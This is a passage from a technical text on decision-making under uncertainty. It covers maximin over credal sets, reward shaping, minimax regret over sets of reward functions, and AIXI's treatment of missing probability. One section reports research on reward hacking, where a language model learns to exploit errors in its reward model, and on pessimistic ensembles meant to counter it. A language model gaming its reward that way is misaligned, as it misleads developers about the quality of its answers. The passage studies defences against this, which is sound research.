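Background rewards don't always change the agent's choice. If the bonus depended on a ball from another urn, with the same limits but no connection to this one, the lowest values would be 2 + 2 = 4 for A and 4 + 2 = 6 for C, so the agent would still take C. The bonus can change the choice only if its worst case and a ticket's worst case can't occur together.

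### Changes that are safe

Adding a term to the reward never changes a maximin agent's choice if the term's expected total is the same for every policy and every distribution in the set. The bonus on black doesn't meet this condition, because its expected value varies with p, even though it is the same for every ticket.

A constant meets both conditions, and changing the unit of reward is safe too, because

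L(αf + c) = αL(f) + c for α > 0.

Kosoy uses this freedom to rescale the rewards of an ordinary bandit to [−1, 1], replacing r with (2r − (r_min + r_max))/(r_max − r_min). The same step is harmless with credal sets, by the formula above.

Adding a constant to each round's reward is safe only if the agent can't affect the number of rounds. In the go-or-stop problem, stopping was worth 0.86 and going was worth at least 0.844, so the robust agent stopped. If every action earns an extra 0.1, stopping is worth 0.96. The value of going now satisfies v = 0.1 + 0.9[p + (1 − p)v], which gives v = 1 for every p, so the agent goes. A Bayesian who puts p at 0.6 would also switch, so the effect isn't specific to credal sets.

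Designers often want to reward progress before the agent reaches its goal. *Potential-based shaping* does this without changing the best policy. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over T steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. If the process goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. If the process can end, the designer has to give every final state a potential of 0. Either way, the return of every history changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the lower expectation of every policy does too. The credal set doesn't have to be rectangular. If it is, the robust Bellman equation has the solution V(s) − Φ(s), and the worst distribution at each step stays the same.

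For example, the designer could give the place between the two linked gates a potential of 0.5. The agent then gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for passing the first gate and loses 0.5 on the next step, whether or not it passes the second. Discounting over one step reduces that loss to 0.45, so the two cancel. A bonus of 0.45 with no later deduction would raise the guaranteed value of the attempt from 0.437 to 0.707, and could lead the agent to try when it should turn back.

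### Reward and loss

Multiplying every reward by −1 swaps the lowest and highest expectations and reverses their signs: L(−f) = −U(f). An agent that works with losses must therefore minimise its *highest* expected loss. If the loss on a ticket is its shortfall from 10, A's expected loss lies between 2 and 8, and C's is 6, so the cautious choice is C, as before. If a programmer replaced rewards with losses but still used each ticket's lowest expectation, the agent would compare 2 with 6 and choose A, following the maximax rule instead. This mistake can't arise in a Bayesian program, because it calculates only one expected value for each ticket.

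Gains and costs also have to be combined before taking the minimum. A ticket that pays 10 on red and costs 4 on black has an expected profit of 14p − 4, which can be as low as −1.2. The lowest expected gain is 2 and the lowest expected cost is 0.8, so subtracting the cost from the gain would wrongly give a safe profit of 1.2.

### Sums and worst steps

All of this assumes that rewards can be added. In the possibilistic processes that Sabbadin studies, rewards may give only a ranking of outcomes, and a history may be worth only as much as its worst step. If one history has steps worth 0.9 and 0.4 and another has two steps worth 0.5 each, the first has the higher undiscounted sum (1.3 against 1.0) but the lower minimum (0.4 against 0.5).

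A sum of rewards suits tasks in which a good round can make up for a bad one, such as delivering parcels or earning money. When nothing later can make up for a failure, as in keeping a patient's oxygen level up during an operation, the minimum is a better fit.

The drowning effect makes the minimum awkward for a learner, because learners make mistakes early on. After a step worth 0.1, the agent no longer has any reason to prefer a step worth 0.9 to one worth 0.2. The rule therefore suits short episodes that start afresh better than a single long one.

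Shaping doesn't work with a minimum either, because a gain on one step doesn't cancel a loss on the next. If the middle state of the steady history has a potential of 0.2, its steps become 0.7 and 0.3 (with γ = 1). Its sum is still 1.0, but its minimum falls below the other history's 0.4. However, the designer can replace all the numbers that an ordinal agent compares, including degrees of possibility, with any others in the same order without changing the agent's choices. The same replacement could change the choices of an agent that sums rewards.

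### A set of reward functions

Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent knows its reward function, as do most of the theories in earlier sections. In practice, people often can't say exactly how much they value each outcome. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, represent this uncertainty by a set of reward functions compatible with what the person has said so far.

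Suppose a cleaning robot must choose one of three modes and keep to it. Its owner cares mainly about either speed or quiet, and the robot doesn't know which:

| | Fast | Quiet | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if speed matters | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Reward if quiet matters | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Maximin picks the balanced mode. Suppose the designer adds 100 to every number in the "quiet" row. An owner who cares about quiet would still rank the modes the same way, so the new row describes the same preferences. But the worst case is now always the "speed" row, and the robot picks the fast mode. If the designer adds 100 to the "speed" row instead, the robot picks the quiet mode. Maximin over a set of reward functions therefore depends on where each function has its zero, which the owner's preferences don't determine.

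Minimax regret is the usual reply. It compares each mode with the best mode under the same reward function, so constants cancel:

| | Fast | Quiet | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if speed matters | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Regret if quiet matters | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Minimax regret selects the balanced mode wherever each row's zero is set, but the choice still depends on each row's scale. Multiplying the "quiet" row by 10 also leaves that owner's preferences unchanged, but the highest regrets become 80, 8 and 30, so the robot picks the quiet mode. The choice also depends on which options are available, as it did with the tickets.

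Another way to remove the zero points is to measure every policy against a fixed reference. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire did this for apprenticeship learning, where an agent watches an expert without knowing the expert's reward function. Their agent looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert. If the expert uses the balanced mode, switching to fast gains 4 or loses 5, and switching to quiet loses 4 or gains 3, so the robot does best to copy the expert. Copying guarantees an advantage of 0, so the agent never has to accept a policy that might be worse.

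For a Markov decision process, Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by the discounted number of times f(s, a) that it is expected to take action a in state s. Its value under the reward function r is then r·f, the sum of r(s, a)f(s, a), and the two rules are

maximin: max over f of min over r of r·f,

minimax regret: min over f of max over r and g of (r·g − r·f),

where g is the policy that the agent might regret not following. Backward planning doesn't work for minimax regret, because it would let an adversary choose a different reward function at every step.

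In the experiments, a program asked questions such as "is this reward at least 5?", and each answer halved the interval of possible values for that reward. In random processes with 50 unknown rewards, it found a policy it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average. It asked about the rewards that affected its regret and left 67.8% of the original uncertainty in place. In a larger problem about sharing out computing resources, it asked about only 12% of the possible rewards, whereas a similar program based on maximin asked about 68%.

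Under the true rewards, the regret-based program's policies did much better than the maximin program's, partly because the random processes had a separate interval for each reward. The worst case is then the bottom of every interval, so a maximin agent ignores the upper limits and never learns that an action might be very good. The comparison is less informative about cases where the unknown rewards are linked, and it assumes that people answer every question correctly. Minimax regret also takes much longer to compute.

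### Pessimism about learned rewards

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the language model's scores rise because it learns to exploit errors in the reward model. An *ensemble* of reward models gives developers a set of reward functions, and they can be pessimistic about which one is right.

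*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They found that the last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but noted that the models can share errors and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

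Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions or approximations of one formula. If the average runs over the ensemble's scores r, the combined score is

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

This is the variational model again, with weights on the reward models as the distributions and a cost c(p) equal to β times their relative entropy from equal weights. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. If eight models give an answer 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8, and the formula gives 0.70 for β = 1 and 0.16 for β = 0.1. For a bell-shaped spread of scores, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. But for these ten models and β = 0.1, that approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score. The paper offers no experiments, so it explains what the rules assume but doesn't show which works best.

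Taking the minimum also brings back the problem of zero points. People's comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so each reward model can have its own zero for each prompt. A model whose scores are low for some prompt will determine the minimum there, as the "speed" row did for the robot. With the mean, these offsets change the scores of all answers equally and don't affect the choice. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the true reward's average to zero for each prompt and adjusts each model's scores to match before taking the minimum.

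No way of combining the scores can remove an error that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a simple proof. Each model's score is the answer's true quality plus that model's error. Raising each answer's quality by an amount h, which can vary between answers, and lowering every model's error on that answer by h leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't show how large the shared error is, and agreement between the models is no evidence that it is small. In one of the paper's tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In credal-set terms, the true reward function lies outside the set, so the worst case within the set guarantees nothing about it.

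The rules were also compared on 120 school mathematics problems, with five models choosing among 32 answers to each. The minimum chose a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12, and the best single model for 9. Using several models gave a modest improvement over using one, but no rule was clearly better than the mean. Only 3% of the answers the language model wrote were correct, so the test could have missed a real difference.

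Developers can also apply pessimism to a single reward model if they have some measure of its uncertainty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. With the reward model alone, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when there were 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with 512 answers.

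On two harder sets of problems, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Accuracy on one set, again with 512 answers, was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination and 22.1% with the penalty alone. This is good evidence that preferring familiar answers can prevent reward hacking, but weaker evidence for pessimism about reward itself, because the penalty also favours answers in the required format and using the reward estimates lowered accuracy on the hardest problems.

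*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) found that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave the same answer widely different scores. The paper's training method lets the language model change less where the reward models disagree more. In a simulated problem with three options, ordinary training had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for the paper's method. However, the theory assumes that errors are independent and average to zero, which excludes shared errors.

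### Hypotheses that stop predicting

An agent's hypotheses may also fail to predict part of the future, so the agent must decide how to value that part. AIXI, the Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, has this problem. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses predict a finite beginning of the history and then run forever without further output. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs. After some history, the agent's hypotheses might therefore give probability 0.5 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other possible one, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

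Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two readings of the missing probability. The usual reading is that it is the chance that the agent dies and the history ends. They argue that it is just as natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. The 0.2 could then belong to either observation, so the first has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The possible distributions form a credal set, and the Choquet integral is again the lowest expected value over that set.

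In their example, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 2. Each time the agent takes action 2, however, the predictions stop with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. A reward in round t counts 2⁻ᵗ, so earning 1 in every round is worth 1 in total. The table adds a third reading due to Ray Solomonoff, which ignores hypotheses that have stopped and rescales the rest:

| Missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
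|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignored | 1 | 2 |

The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so under total ignorance the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 in every round. The agent is therefore guaranteed a total of 1, and the extra unit from action 2 adds 1/3. This means that an agent plays safe if it treats the gap as death, but not if it treats the gap as ignorance and assumes the worst case.

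Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree if the possible rewards are finite in number, never negative and include 0. The worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. In the example, subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them 0 and 1. Under both readings, action 1 is then worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3. The subtraction reverses the choice of the agent that expects death, while the agent that assumes ignorance prefers action 2 by 1/3 either way. Shifting every reward by the same constant is sure to preserve the agent's choice only if the history can't end, and only the ignorance reading guarantees that.

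If rewards can be negative, the two readings differ again. An agent that expects death may welcome it as an end to its losses, a problem that Wyeth and Hutter credit to earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter. An agent that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know expects the lowest reward forever, so it has no such motive. The Choquet integral assigns an interrupted history the value of its worst possible continuation, so it can't represent an agent that ranks death above the worst continuation or below all of them.

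The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. With non-negative utilities, a computer can approximate a policy's value from below by running the programs for longer and longer. New output only reduces the missing probability, so the worst case can only improve. Under the death reading with negative rewards, new output can also lower the value, so this method fails in general.

Both readings also work when the agent assigns utility to whole histories instead of summing rewards, as long as events in the distant future make little difference. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1 − 1/t in round t, waiting another round is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing.

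Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the agent's real chance of dying. They acknowledge that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.
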